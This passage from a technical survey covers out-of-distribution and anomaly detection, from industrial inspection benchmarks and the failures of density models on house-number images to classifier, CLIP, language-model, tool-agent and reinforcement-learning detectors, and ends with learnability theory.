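Industrial inspection systems often model only normal data, because factories have many images of intact products but few of defects, and nobody can list every possible defect in advance. The standard benchmark is MVTec AD, whose 5,354 images show ten kinds of object, such as bottles and screws, and five textures, such as leather. *Multi-AD* (2026) reports 73 types of defect in the dataset. *MambaADv2* (2026) lists 3,629 normal images for training and 1,725 images for testing.

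The categories are small, ranging from 60 training images for toothbrushes to 391 for hazelnuts. Detectors can work with so few images because intact parts photographed under controlled conditions look very similar, whereas chest X-rays vary far more between healthy patients.

The leading detectors now perform similarly. *SwinAD* (2026), which reconstructs a network's features instead of pixels, compares detectors that use a single model for all 15 categories. Dinomaly, an earlier detector, was slightly better on several measures of detecting whether an image contains a defect, while SwinAD was better at marking the defective pixels.

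Results are much worse if a detector has to learn the categories one after another, as it might when a factory adds products. *Exploring Multimodal Prompts For Unsupervised Continuous Anomaly Detection* (2026) reports that after training on the last category, the average AUROC for whole images was 0.623 for a detector called CFA and 0.539 for CSFlow, which is based on a normalizing flow. CSFlow still scored 0.997 on zippers but only 0.129 on bottles, so it usually ranked intact bottles as more unusual than broken ones. Forgetting lowered AUROC by an average of 0.361 for CFA and 0.426 for CSFlow, which implies that both had scored above 0.9 before learning later categories.

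*Beyond Academic Benchmarks* (2025) finds critical gaps between such benchmarks and what industry requires. One gap is how common defects are. About 73% of the test images show a defect, according to the per-category counts in *Mahalanobis PatchCore*. If a detector catches 95% of defects and wrongly flags 5% of intact parts, 98% of its alarms on this test set are correct. On a production line with one defect per thousand parts, the figure is 1.9%, as in the hospital example.

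### House numbers that look more normal than the training data

In theory, a good enough generative model should give unfamiliar images a low density. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, tested this with Glow, a normalizing flow. They trained it on CIFAR-10, which contains photographs of animals and vehicles, and then gave it images from SVHN, which contains photographs of house numbers.

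They reported likelihoods in bits per dimension, which is −log₂ p(x) divided by the number of values in the image. Fewer bits mean a higher likelihood. New CIFAR-10 images averaged 3.464 bits and the house numbers 2.389. An image has 3,072 values, so the gap adds up to about 3,300 bits, and the density at a typical house number was about 2³³⁰⁰ times that at a typical CIFAR-10 image. Such a model is a worse detector than random guessing, which has an AUROC of 0.5. Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019), in *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models*, measured an AUROC of 0.083 for the same pair of data sets.

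Nalisnick and colleagues found the same result in two kinds of generative model besides Glow and in several other pairs of data sets. Averaging five separately trained models made no difference, and the gap was present throughout training. The effect was one-sided, however, because a model trained on house numbers did give CIFAR-10 photographs a lower likelihood than house numbers.

Simplicity accounts for much of this. Nalisnick and colleagues observe that pixels in house-number images have roughly the same average values as those in CIFAR-10 but vary less. Their approximate calculation for a restricted type of flow predicts that such images get a higher likelihood whatever the network's weights are. Making photographs greyer also raised their likelihood, and images of a single colour had the highest of all, at 0.589 bits. When Serrà and colleagues simplified images of random noise by averaging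 them over larger and larger blocks, the likelihood rose steadily.

### Where the density is highest, there may be no data

An input can have a very high density and still be nothing like the data. For example, if the data follow a 1,000-dimensional Gaussian distribution whose coordinates are independent standard normal variables, the density is proportional to exp(−‖x‖²/2), so it peaks at the origin.

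Samples from a standard Gaussian in 1,000 dimensions are almost never close to the origin. Each coordinate adds 1 to the squared length on average, so a sample's distance from the origin is about √1,000 = 31.6, and nearly all samples lie between 29.5 and 33.7. The density at the origin is e⁵⁰⁰ (about 10²¹⁷) times as high as at this distance, but a ball of radius 1 has about 1/10¹⁵⁰⁰ of the volume of a ball of radius 31.6. Probability is density times volume, so a sample has almost no chance of falling near the origin.

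The thin shell that contains nearly all the samples is called the typical set. In *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019) suggest that images of house numbers, like points near the origin, have a high density but lie outside the typical set. As evidence, they note that a model trained on photographs of clothing gave an all-black image the highest density of any image tested but never generated one.

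### Density depends on the coordinates

A more basic problem occurs even in one dimension and with a perfect model. Density is probability per unit of volume, so stretching or squeezing the scale changes it.

Suppose a pixel's brightness x lies between 0 and 1 and has density 2x. The density is 0.4 at x = 0.2 and 1.6 at x = 0.8, so the darker value looks more unusual. Now suppose the scanner stores a power of x instead. This loses no information, since anyone can recover x.

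| Stored value | Density at x = 0.2 | Density at x = 0.8 | Which looks more unusual |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | 0.4 | 1.6 | 0.2 |
| x² | 1 | 1 | Neither |
| x⁴ | 12.5 | 0.78 | 0.8 |

*Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* (Le Lan and Dinh, 2020) generalises this. Under weak assumptions, an invertible change of coordinates can make any distribution uniform, so that every input has the same density. Other changes can make density rank the inputs in any order. Le Lan and Dinh argue that a sound method, given unlimited data and a perfect model, should give the same verdict in all coordinates, because changing coordinates does not change the patient in the image. The verdict of a density-based method can change with the coordinates even under these ideal conditions.

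The argument shows that a density detector relies on an assumption about which coordinates are suitable, though density may still work in some coordinates. Pixel values are just the coordinates in which cameras deliver images.

### Three repairs and where they fail

**Likelihood ratios.** *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Ren, Liu and colleagues, 2019) attributes the unreliability of likelihood scores to background statistics, which familiar and unfamiliar inputs can share. In the paper's main application, a model trained on DNA sequences from known bacteria has to flag sequences from unknown ones. The model's likelihood depended heavily on the proportion of the letters G and C in a sequence, which is a poor indicator of whether the species is new. Ren and colleagues therefore trained a second model on copies of the data with some letters replaced at random. These replacements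 destroy the characteristic patterns but preserve the general statistics, so the second model learns only the background. The score is the first model's log-likelihood minus the second's.

In a made-up example, a model gives an ID X-ray a log-likelihood of −1,000 for the background and −300 for the lungs, a total of −1,300. An OOD X-ray with a larger black margin, which is easy to predict, gets −700 and −400, a total of −1,100, so it looks more normal than the ID X-ray. If the background model gives the same values for the backgrounds but −450 for each pair of lungs, subtracting its totals from the first model's leaves +150 for the ID X-ray and +50 for the OOD X-ray, which correctly ranks the ID X-ray as more normal.

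On the DNA data, the AUROC rose from 0.626 to 0.755, which still leaves about a quarter of the pairs in the wrong order. The method assumes that both models capture the background equally well. Developers also have to choose how many letters to replace. Ren and colleagues tuned this number on a separate set of OOD data, which a hospital may not have, but they also show that simulated OOD data can take its place.

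**Correction for complexity.** Serrà and colleagues subtract the size of the losslessly compressed image from the model's −log₂ p(x), with both measured in bits per dimension. Simple images compress well, so the correction removes the advantage that simplicity gives them. If a photograph compresses to 4.5 bits per dimension and a house number to 2.8, and their −log₂ p(x) values are 3.5 and 2.4, the corrected scores are −1.0 and −0.4. The house number now has the higher score, so it counts as more unusual.

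The table shows AUROCs for two models trained on CIFAR-10. PixelCNN++ predicts an image pixel by pixel.

| Test images | Glow | Glow, corrected | PixelCNN++ | PixelCNN++, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | 0.083 | 0.950 | 0.083 | 0.929 |
| Traffic signs | 0.609 | 0.931 | 0.599 | 0.870 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.582 | 0.736 | 0.526 | 0.535 |
| TinyImageNet | 0.663 | 0.716 | 0.642 | 0.589 |
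| New CIFAR-10 images (ID) | 0.564 | 0.618 | 0.506 | 0.514 |

The correction works on house numbers and traffic signs but does little for photographs of other everyday objects. Even the 0.736 for CIFAR-100 overstates its performance, because Serrà and colleagues compared the test images with the model's training images, and new CIFAR-10 images, which are ID, already reach 0.618 by that comparison. Near-OOD inputs are the hard cases. A chest X-ray with tuberculosis, for example, is about as complex as one without it, so correcting for complexity is unlikely to help tell them apart.

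**Typicality tests.** Nalisnick and colleagues' 2019 test compares the average of −log p(x) over a batch of images with the average for the training data. It flags the batch if the difference is large, whether the likelihood is too high or too low. With Glow trained on CIFAR-10 and a false-alarm rate of about 1%, the test flagged 42% of batches of two house-number images and all batches of ten.

It flagged only about 20% of batches of CIFAR-100 images, even with 150 images in each batch. When Glow was trained on photographs of celebrities' faces, the likelihoods of CIFAR images matched those of the faces almost perfectly, so no threshold could have separated them. Needing batches is also a drawback for a hospital, which has to decide about one patient at a time.

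Li and colleagues object that typicality also depends on an arbitrary choice. In the 1,000-dimensional Gaussian, the point whose coordinates all equal 1 is about 31.6 from the origin, which is a typical distance for a sample. But its coordinates average 1, while a sample's coordinates almost always average within 0.1 of zero. By that measure, the origin is typical and this point is extremely unusual. Le Lan and Dinh point out that changing coordinates to make the distribution uniform also defeats the test, because every batch then passes.

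The problem persists in newer generative models. *Likelihood-based Out-of-Distribution Detection with Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2023) found that input complexity also strongly affects the likelihoods of diffusion models. *A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) notes that all these repairs still reduce the model's output to one or a few numbers derived from the likelihood, and proposes comparing the responses of the model's inner nodes instead.

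### The best model of the data is not the best detector

Li and colleagues mainly criticize detectors built on classifiers, but they also argue that density is the wrong measure. A detector needs to determine whether an input is more probable under some other distribution, which depends on the ratio p(x | OOD) / p(x), and a model of the training data estimates only the denominator. A change of coordinates leaves this ratio unchanged because it rescales both densities by the same factor.

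In one example, ID inputs are single numbers from N(0, 1), the normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and OOD inputs come from N(2, 1). The detector models the ID data as N(μ, 1) and treats inputs far from μ as unusual. The model that best fits the ID data has μ = 0. With this model, the detector's AUROC is only 0.855, because it wrongly treats an ID input of −2 as just as unusual as an OOD input of 2.

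| Model mean μ | AUROC if OOD inputs come from N(2, 1) | AUROC if they come from N(−2, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.855 | 0.855 |
| −1 | 0.919 | 0.500 |
| Towards −∞ | 0.921 | 0.079 |

Moving μ to the left improves the detector even though it makes the model worse. When μ is far to the left, the detector ranks larger numbers as more unusual. This is the best possible ranking here because the ratio of the two densities, exp(2x − 2), always increases with x.

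The last column, which is not part of Li and colleagues' example, limits what we can conclude from the example. The badly fitting models detect OOD inputs better only because those inputs happen to lie on the right. If they could lie on either side, the model with μ = 0 would be the sensible choice. The example shows that the best detector depends on what the OOD inputs are like, and a hospital doesn't know this about its next unfamiliar patient.

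The same conflict appears with real images. Li and colleagues fitted a mixture of Gaussians to a network's features for ImageNet photographs, then gradually replaced its covariance matrix with the identity matrix. The model fitted the data steadily worse, but its AUROC for detecting photographs of new classes kept rising. *OOD Detection with immature Models* (2025) reports that partly trained generative models performed at least as well as fully trained ones as detectors, and mostly better.

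A very detailed model can be a poor detector because it captures differences that don't matter. Li and colleagues imagine a training set with 1,000 breeds of dog and 10 breeds of cat. If dogs and cats are equally common overall, each breed of dog is a hundredth as common as each breed of cat. A model that captures the frequency of every breed treats any dog as 100 times as unusual as any cat. A model that captures only the overall frequencies of dogs and cats would be better at flagging other animals.

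Choosing what to model is therefore part of building the detector. *Revisiting Likelihood-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection by Modeling Representations* (Ding, Aleksandrauskas and colleagues, 2025) computes likelihoods with a diffusion model on a pretrained network's representations instead of on pixels, and reports results on par with the best existing methods. This suggests that likelihood can work when the representation already discards most irrelevant information. But Li and colleagues' mixture of Gaussians also used a network's features, and a closer fit still made detection worse.

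## Detecting unfamiliar inputs from a trained classifier

Hospital A's pneumonia classifier already computes a representation and two logits for every X-ray. A detector can turn these numbers into a score with little extra computation and without a separate model of the training images. The numbers also leave out much of the pixel detail that causes errors in density models. But training preserves only information that helps distinguish pneumonia from healthy lungs, so the representation may lack the signs of another disease.

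### Scores based on the logits

The simplest score, which Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed in 2016, is the classifier's highest softmax probability:

max over classes c of exp(z_c) / Σ_k exp(z_k),

where z_c is the logit of class c. The detector flags inputs for which this value is low. Li and colleagues note that it remains highly competitive with more elaborate scores.

Liu and colleagues' energy score (2020) uses the logarithm of the softmax denominator, log Σ_k exp(z_k), which is a smooth version of the highest logit. An input counts as unusual when this value is low, or equivalently when the energy, which is its negative, is high.

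The two scores can disagree. Suppose a classifier with three classes gives these logits for two inputs:

| Logits | Highest softmax probability | Log-sum-exp |
|---|---|---|
| (4, 1, 0) | 0.94 | 4.1 |
| (10, 9, 9) | 0.58 | 10.6 |

An input with logits (10, 9, 9) is more unusual than one with logits (4, 1, 0) when judged by softmax probability, but less unusual when judged by log-sum-exp. Softmax depends only on the gaps between the logits, so adding 6 to every logit leaves it unchanged but raises the log-sum-exp by 6. De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues (2026), in *Level, Sharpness, and Corpus*, call the highest logit the level and its lead over the average logit the sharpness, and show that neither can in general be computed from the other.

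Which ranking is better depends on the inputs. An ordinary photograph of a cat and a dog may have high logits for both classes, and so a high level but low sharpness. An unfamiliar object that vaguely resembles a cat and nothing else may have a low level but high sharpness.

### Scores based on the representation

The Mahalanobis score, which Lee and colleagues introduced in 2018, measures how far an input's representation h is from the nearest class:

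min over classes c of (h − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ_c).

Here μ_c is the average representation of class c in the training data, and Σ is the covariance matrix, which describes how the representations vary around these averages. The distance therefore gives more weight to deviations in directions where the training data vary little. Suppose the representations have two uncorrelated features, with variances of 4 and 0.25 within each class. A representation 2 units from the class average scores 2² / 4 = 1 if it deviates only in the first feature and 2² / 0.25 = 16 if it deviates only in the second.

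This score works best if each class forms a single elliptical cloud. If a class's representations formed a ring, an input at the empty centre would get a score of zero. A nearest-neighbour detector avoids this mistake, but it has to store and search the training representations.

ViM, short for virtual-logit matching, combines the representation with the logits. It finds the directions in which the training representations vary most and measures the length of the part of h that lies outside them. It then multiplies this length by a constant estimated from the training data and treats the result, called the virtual logit, as the logit of one additional class. The softmax probability of this class is the anomaly score. With the logits (4, 1, 0), a virtual logit of 2 gives a score of 0.11. If that part of h were three times as long, the virtual logit would be 6 and the score 0.87.

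### Why a network can be confident far from its training data

Hein and colleagues proved in 2019 that classifiers built from ReLUs and linear layers become more certain as an input moves away from the training data.

When an input x is multiplied by a growing number α, each logit of a ReLU network is piecewise linear in α, because each ReLU is linear except where its input changes sign. There are finitely many such changes, so beyond some value of α every logit follows a straight line a_cα + b_c. The logit with the largest slope a_c eventually exceeds the others by a margin that grows without limit, so its softmax probability approaches 1. The only exceptions are directions in which two or more logits tie for the largest slope, and under a mild condition on the weights almost no direction has such a tie.

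The small two-input network used earlier to explain verifiers behaves this way. If its score is the logit for "pneumonia" minus the logit for "healthy", the input (1, 0.5) has a score of 1 and a 73% probability of pneumonia. At (10, 5), the score is 10 and the probability is 99.995%.

Log-sum-exp fails in the same way if the steepest line rises. Distance-based scores usually do better because the representation also moves along a straight line, so unless it stops changing, it keeps getting farther from every class average.

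The theorem applies to inputs whose values grow without limit, but pixel values stay between 0 and 1, so it doesn't prove that the pneumonia classifier will be confident about a photograph of a dog. It does show that ordinary training doesn't automatically make a classifier uncertain about inputs far from the training data.

### Outlier exposure and ensembles

Developers can train for this uncertainty. Outlier exposure, a method from 2018, adds a collection of outliers to the training data and uses the loss

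average cross-entropy on ID images + α × average cross-entropy between the predictions on outliers and equal probabilities for all classes.

With two classes, the outlier term is smallest, at 0.69, when the network gives each class a probability of 0.5. It rises to 2.31 when the network gives one of them 0.99.

Li and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10, using other everyday photographs as outliers. Outlier exposure improved the detection of most kinds of new classes, though not of handwritten digits, which look very different from the outliers. However, accuracy fell by more than 10 percentage points on images of the ten known classes that came from other collections or had added noise and blur. The network had learned to assign low confidence to a wide range of inputs, including many that an ordinarily trained network classifies correctly. At hospital B, a network trained this way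 could detect more patients with tuberculosis but misread more of the new scanner's ordinary images.

Developers could instead add a class for "anything else". Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of the extra class. It assigned bottles and cans to that class but failed to do the same for hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines than cups.

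An ensemble consists of several networks trained separately for the same task. They tend to agree where they have seen plenty of data, so disagreement can serve as a sign of unfamiliarity. A standard formula separates it from ordinary ambiguity:

entropy of the average prediction = average entropy of the predictions + disagreement.

Suppose two networks give probabilities of pneumonia of 0.99 and 0.01. The average is 0.5, which has an entropy of 0.693. Each network's prediction has an entropy of 0.056, so the disagreement is the difference, 0.637. If both networks give 0.5, the average is the same but the disagreement is zero.

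Li and colleagues object that disagreement measures how much the training data leave open about the classifier's weights. With unlimited data from hospital A, the networks would agree on every image, including those from patients with tuberculosis. In a test with the classes airplane, dog and truck, they modeled uncertainty about the last layer's weights with a Gaussian distribution, and OOD detection got worse as the training set grew. The experiment used an approximation on one network's features, so it doesn't measure how quickly full ensembles lose their advantage. Ensemble disagreement may still be useful to a hospital with limited data.

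### The case against detectors built on classifiers

Li and colleagues think that all these methods share a flaw that no better score can repair. Their argument has these premises:

1. An OOD detector has to determine whether an input comes from a different distribution.
2. Training rewards a classifier only for features that help to separate its own classes.
3. An unfamiliar input can therefore have the same representation as a familiar one, and then it also has the same logits.
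4. Even if the representations differ, the directions that reveal the difference depend on the OOD inputs, which developers don't have in advance.
5. Uncertainty about the label isn't uncertainty about the source. A familiar input can be ambiguous, and an unfamiliar one can clearly resemble a single class.

They conclude that distance in the representation and uncertainty about the label are proxies for the quantity a detector needs, and that changing the formula can't remove the resulting errors.

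In one experiment, a network learned to distinguish airplanes, cats and trucks with 95% accuracy and was then given photographs of dogs. The training task did not require features that separate dogs from cats, and their representations overlapped almost completely. The Mahalanobis score had an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than chance.

For larger networks, Li and colleagues estimated how much of the error comes from such overlap. They trained an "oracle", a linear classifier, on labelled ID and OOD representations and tested it on held-out examples. No real detector has this information. On ImageNet and a set of photographs of other classes called ImageNet-OOD, the error (one minus the oracle's AUROC) was still above 5% for the largest model, a version of DINOv2 pretrained on a huge collection of internet images. Li and colleagues call this error irreducible, which is too strong, because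 a detector with curved boundaries could find differences that a linear one misses. It is still a sensible estimate of what simple detectors can achieve.

The choice of directions also caused errors. For four networks trained on ImageNet, Li and colleagues used the OOD data to choose the number of principal components (the directions in which the representations vary most) for the Mahalanobis score. This raised its AUROC by more than 10 points on average. But a choice that suited ImageNet-OOD made the score worse at detecting textures and wild plants and animals, so there was no single good choice to make in advance.

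To test detectors based on uncertainty about the label, they used 14 networks with ImageNet as the ID data and three sets of OOD images. The average FPR@95 was 66.5% for the highest softmax probability and above 60% for the highest logit, energy and entropy, so at the usual threshold these detectors accept most of the OOD images. The networks' confidence was as high on photographs of striped patterns as on ImageNet photographs. It was low on many ImageNet photographs that show several objects, and the scores separated these from ImageNet-OOD with an AUROC of only about 0.6. A language model fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another also accepted at least 95% of sentence pairs from an unfamiliar source.

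Balachandran (2026), in *Decodable but Not Detectable*, found a similar gap between an oracle and real detectors. He switched off parts of a network at random and recorded how its representation of each input changed. Across 19 settings with images, documents and text, the oracle, a linear classifier trained with OOD labels, used these changes to distinguish ID from OOD inputs with an AUROC of 0.87 to 1.00. No detector fitted to ID data alone closed the gap. In the hardest case, a newsgroup about Macintosh hardware, the detectors scored between 0.51 and 0.60, while the oracle scored 0.88.

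His study also shows that a poor result can come from a faulty test. On a benchmark of scanned documents, his detector had an AUROC of 0.326. The supposedly unfamiliar class, memos, was among the classes the network had learned, and the detector's reference data also contained memos. After he removed the memos and retrained the network, his detector's AUROC rose to 0.911, and a plain Mahalanobis score's rose from 0.555 to 0.937. This mistake can't explain the 0.537 for dogs, since Li and colleagues' network had never seen a dog in training.

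### Distant inputs and large pretrained models

These detectors have produced good results on inputs that are plainly different from the training data. Many of the best results come from large models pretrained on broad collections of images. These models have learned far more than the differences between a few classes, so the second premise of Li and colleagues' argument doesn't hold for them.

In *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning*, Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil (2026) used DINOv3, a family of image models that Meta trained without labels. They left the models unchanged and fitted one Gaussian to the representations of the ID images, ignoring their classes. The table shows the AUROC of the resulting Mahalanobis score. SSB-hard and NINCO are sets of near-OOD photographs.

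| DINOv3 model | CIFAR-10 against house numbers | CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-200 against SSB-hard | ImageNet-200 against NINCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.997 | 0.864 | 0.714 | 0.700 |
| Base | 0.990 | 0.923 | 0.795 | 0.800 |
| Large | 0.983 | 0.970 | 0.865 | 0.908 |

The house numbers that density models rated as more normal than the training data are easy to detect with a trained classifier. Larger models mainly help with near-OOD images, and they also make the choice of score less important. On ImageNet-200, the gap in average AUROC between this score and a more complicated one based on a diffusion model shrank from 0.093 with the small model to 0.005 with the large one.

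These results weaken the claim that ID and OOD inputs must overlap, but they don't solve the problem of choosing directions. Li and colleagues found that the gap between the best detector and the oracle remained large as models grew. Even with the largest model, the AUROC was 0.908, which means that about one in eleven pairs of an ID and an OOD input is ranked in the wrong order.

Part of the gain may come from pretraining on images like those in the test. Li and colleagues found that classifiers pretrained on ImageNet-21K, the larger collection from which ImageNet-OOD comes, had a much higher AUROC but almost the same accuracy. A model that has seen thousands of photographs of foxes can easily separate foxes from dogs, whichever of the two a developer later labels OOD. A hospital would benefit only if the pretraining data contained enough X-rays of the diseases it wants to detect.

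### Detecting errors instead of unfamiliar inputs

Another reply questions the first premise, because a hospital wants to know when the classifier is wrong, and a shift in distribution is only a clue to that. The detector doesn't need to flag an image from the new scanner if the classifier labels it correctly. It should always flag an image from a patient with tuberculosis, and any image from hospital A that the classifier gets wrong.

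Researchers measure how well confidence separates correct predictions from wrong ones by sorting the inputs from most to least confident and calculating the error rate among the top one, the top two and so on. The average of these rates approximates the area under the risk–coverage curve, and lower is better. If three of four predictions are right and the wrong one is the least confident, the error rates are 0, 0, 0 and 0.25, averaging 0.06. If the wrong one is the most confident, they are 1, 0.5, 0.33 and 0.25, averaging 0.52.

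Under this measure, uncertainty about an ambiguous ID image no longer counts as a false alarm if the classifier is likely to get the image wrong, so half of Li and colleagues' fifth premise no longer applies. The other half still applies because a confident answer for a patient with tuberculosis is an error by any definition, and a score based on confidence will miss it.

*A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, 2025) used two measures of this kind to compare 22 scores on four collections of small photographs. Simple scores based on the class probabilities were best at finding misclassified ID images. For OOD images, the best scores depended on the network and on how far the images were from the training data. With a convolutional network, energy and the highest logit did best on near-OOD images,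 and scores that use the geometry of the representation did best on distant ones. With a pretrained transformer fine-tuned on the same data, the best scores for distant images were mostly those that, like ViM, measure the part of the representation outside its usual directions.

Two medical benchmarks produced different results. In one, no score beat the highest softmax probability across all sources of error, while in the other, scores based on the representation did best, so a hospital can't simply adopt the score that did best in a published comparison.

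Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier therefore tried to predict good scores from the classifier itself. They measured how tightly each class's representations cluster and how well the class averages align with the last layer's weights. Using these measurements from one type of convolutional network, they shortlisted scores for another type without any OOD data. The best score on each shortlist came 55% to 80% closer to the best possible result than the strongest single score did.

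That comparison makes the method look better than it is, because a shortlist contains about eight of the 22 scores and the hospital would still have to find the best one. Compared with random shortlists of the same size, the improvement was 36% to 65%. On ImageNet networks and fine-tuned transformers, random shortlists did about as well as the method's.

### Vision-language models

For many pretrained models, nobody outside the company that built them knows the training distribution. CLIP, which OpenAI trained on pairs of images and captions from the internet, is an example. Researchers therefore define "in-distribution" by the task. A user lists some class names, and any image that belongs to none of them counts as out-of-distribution (OOD), even if CLIP was trained on thousands of similar images.

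CLIP turns images and texts into vectors of the same length. It classifies an image by comparing its vector with those of phrases such as "a photo of a cat", using the cosine of the angle between them as the logit. The standard score, called MCM, is the highest softmax probability of these logits divided by a temperature T. When T is large compared with the differences between the logits, De la Jara and colleagues show that for K classes

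MCM ≈ 1/K + (highest logit − average logit) / (KT).

MCM thus measures only how far the highest similarity exceeds the others. With T = 1, the similarities (0.30, 0.20, 0.19) and (0.24, 0.14, 0.13) both give a score of 0.357, although the first image matches every class name better.

De la Jara and colleagues tested seven scores with CLIP on 17 ID datasets. Each score misclassified at least 89% of the OOD images as ID on at least one dataset. When the classes were bird species, the FPR@95 was 23% for MCM and 2% for the highest logit. MCM did better than the highest logit on ImageNet, where ID images tend to match one class name much better than the rest. It was close to chance on satellite images and line drawings, where even ID images matched no class name clearly. In a comparison of three vision-language models, the best score depended on the model for seven of 13 tasks.

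Adding words beyond the class names can improve or worsen detection. NegLabel adds words from WordNet, an English word database, and treats an image as unusual if it matches these words better than it matches the class names. Compared with MCM, it lowered FPR@95 by 13.1 points on ImageNet but raised it by 6.8 points on CIFAR-100 and 38.4 points on handwritten digits. About 90% of the added words were the same in all three cases, so they suited some tasks and not others.

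De la Jara and colleagues convert the base score, the level and the sharpness into percentiles among ID images and use the lowest of the three as a combined score. An image at the 60th percentile for MCM but the 3rd for level scores 3 at most. Without any OOD data, this reduced MCM's average FPR@95 from 42.6% to 30.5%, so nearly a third of OOD images are still accepted as ID.

Specialised images are harder for detectors built on CLIP. *ICONIC-444* (2026), a dataset of industrial photographs, includes an almond task on which these detectors generally did worse than detectors designed for the purpose. *COOkeD* (2025) reports that none of five CLIP-based detectors reached an AUROC above 0.70 when the classes were kinds of texture and the OOD images were similar to them. Adding a classifier trained on the ID data narrowed the gap between near and far OOD images. Models trained on images alone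 may be a better starting point, since *Equipping Vision Foundation Model with Mixture of Experts for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) found that DINOv2's features beat CLIP's by a large margin with ImageNet as the ID data.

Another approach is to ask a multimodal language model whether an image is unfamiliar. *Vision Also You Need* (2026) does this over several rounds of conversation and reports consistent improvements over the energy score on ImageNet subsets and on collections of bird, car, food and pet images. Such models handle these everyday subjects well, so the results don't show how the method would perform on X-rays.

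### Language models and tool-using agents

A large language model's training data are too broad to define what is unfamiliar, so developers use a sample of ordinary requests instead. Barkley and colleagues average the model's internal vectors over all the words of a request and fit a detector to these averages. The system can reject an unfamiliar request, or send it elsewhere, before the model starts to respond. The more complex of their two detectors adds 5.4 milliseconds on a single graphics card.

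A larger language model isn't always a better detector. On requests to a virtual assistant, some for tasks it didn't support, the Mahalanobis score's AUROC rose from 0.856 to 0.903 as the Qwen3 language model grew from 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. But on film reviews, with other kinds of text as OOD inputs, Qwen3's best result was 0.951, while BERT, a much smaller model from 2018, reached 0.965.

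An agent that uses tools can also fail on a perfectly familiar request. Suppose a user asks for a flight to Sydney without giving a date, and the agent makes one up and calls the booking program. Vijayvargiya and Lokesh (2026), in *Actionable Hallucination Detection*, tested ways of catching such invented details. They trained the detectors on one collection of tasks and tested them on new tasks of the same kind and on a different collection, based on real-world services. These are the AUROCs for an agent built on Qwen3 with 4 billion parameters:

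| Detector | Same kind of task | Different collection |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty about each word | 0.674 | 0.485 |
| Variation in meaning between repeated answers | 0.639 | 0.460 |
| Linear classifier on the agent's internal vectors | 0.782 | 0.616 |
| Separate language model as judge | 0.915 | 0.884 |
| Adapter that modifies the internal vectors | 0.966 | 0.925 |

The uncertainty-based scores do poorly because the agent often invents details with confidence. On the second collection, they were no better than chance. This is a problem for the proposal to detect errors instead of unfamiliar inputs, since an error detector trained on familiar tasks can itself fail under a distribution shift. Vijayvargiya and Lokesh's adapter seems to avoid this problem in the table. But with an agent built on a different language model, its AUROC fell from 0.926 to 0.649, and the judge's from 0.903 to 0.630.

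### Reinforcement-learning agents

A reinforcement-learning agent learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn a reward. Each action affects what the agent observes next, so a fault can disrupt the sequence of observations even when each one looks normal on its own. For example, if sensor readings arrive several steps late, each reading is still familiar. A detector can catch the delay only by checking whether the readings fit the agent's recent actions.

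*OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) tested eight detectors on an agent that lands a simulated spacecraft. It introduced nine kinds of fault at step 166 of episodes lasting up to 500 steps. AUROC compares a detector's scores after the fault with its scores from the same steps of a fault-free episode. The table shows the best detector by AUROC for five of the faults. An alarm delay of 334 steps means the detector never raised the alarm.

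| Fault | Best detector | AUROC | Average alarm delay (steps) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy sensors | Statistics over a time window | 0.999 | 0.1 |
| Engine command gets stuck | Density of observations | 0.919 | 45 |
| Every movement is larger than normal | Prediction of the next state | 0.927 | 297 |
| Sensors report late | Prediction of the next state | 0.697 | 323 |
| Movements are larger only when the main engine fires | Prediction of the next state | 0.636 | 334 |

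Comparing matching steps matters because scores can drift during a normal flight. One detector, which measures how quickly similar trajectories diverge, had an average AUROC of 0.901 when Mittag and colleagues compared late steps with early ones. Drift accounted for much of this result, and the detector's AUROC fell to 0.539 when they compared matching steps.

A good AUROC also doesn't guarantee a timely alarm. The detector that predicts the next state had the highest average AUROC, 0.874, but its threshold was the highest score seen on held-out normal flights, which few faulty steps exceeded. When the fault made every movement larger than normal, this detector took an average of 297 steps to raise the alarm. The detector based on statistics over a time window had a slightly lower AUROC than the next-state detector on this fault, 0.899, but needed 27 steps. Mittag and colleagues tested a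 single agent in a single simulation, so the ranking may not carry over to other agents. The delay is a problem wherever an agent keeps acting until the alarm is raised.

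## What can be guaranteed about flagging and abstaining

A detector's benchmark score measures its performance on the out-of-distribution inputs in that benchmark, but a hospital would want a guarantee that covers future patients. Theoretical results rule out the most useful guarantee, that a detector trained only on familiar images will catch anything unfamiliar. Weaker guarantees are possible, and each limits a different kind of error.

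### When familiar and unfamiliar inputs overlap

Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) posed the question in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* and extended their answer in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024). In their setting, an algorithm receives labelled examples from the ID distribution only. In use, an unknown share α of the inputs comes from an OOD distribution that the algorithm has never sampled. Leaving aside confusion among the known classes, the detector's error is

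error = (1 − α) × false-alarm rate + α × miss rate.

The false-alarm rate is the share of ID inputs that the detector flags, and the miss rate is the share of OOD inputs that it accepts. Learnability is defined for a list of possible pairs of ID and OOD distributions. OOD detection is learnable for that list if, as the training set grows, one algorithm's expected error approaches the lowest error its family of detectors can achieve, at the same rate for every pair.

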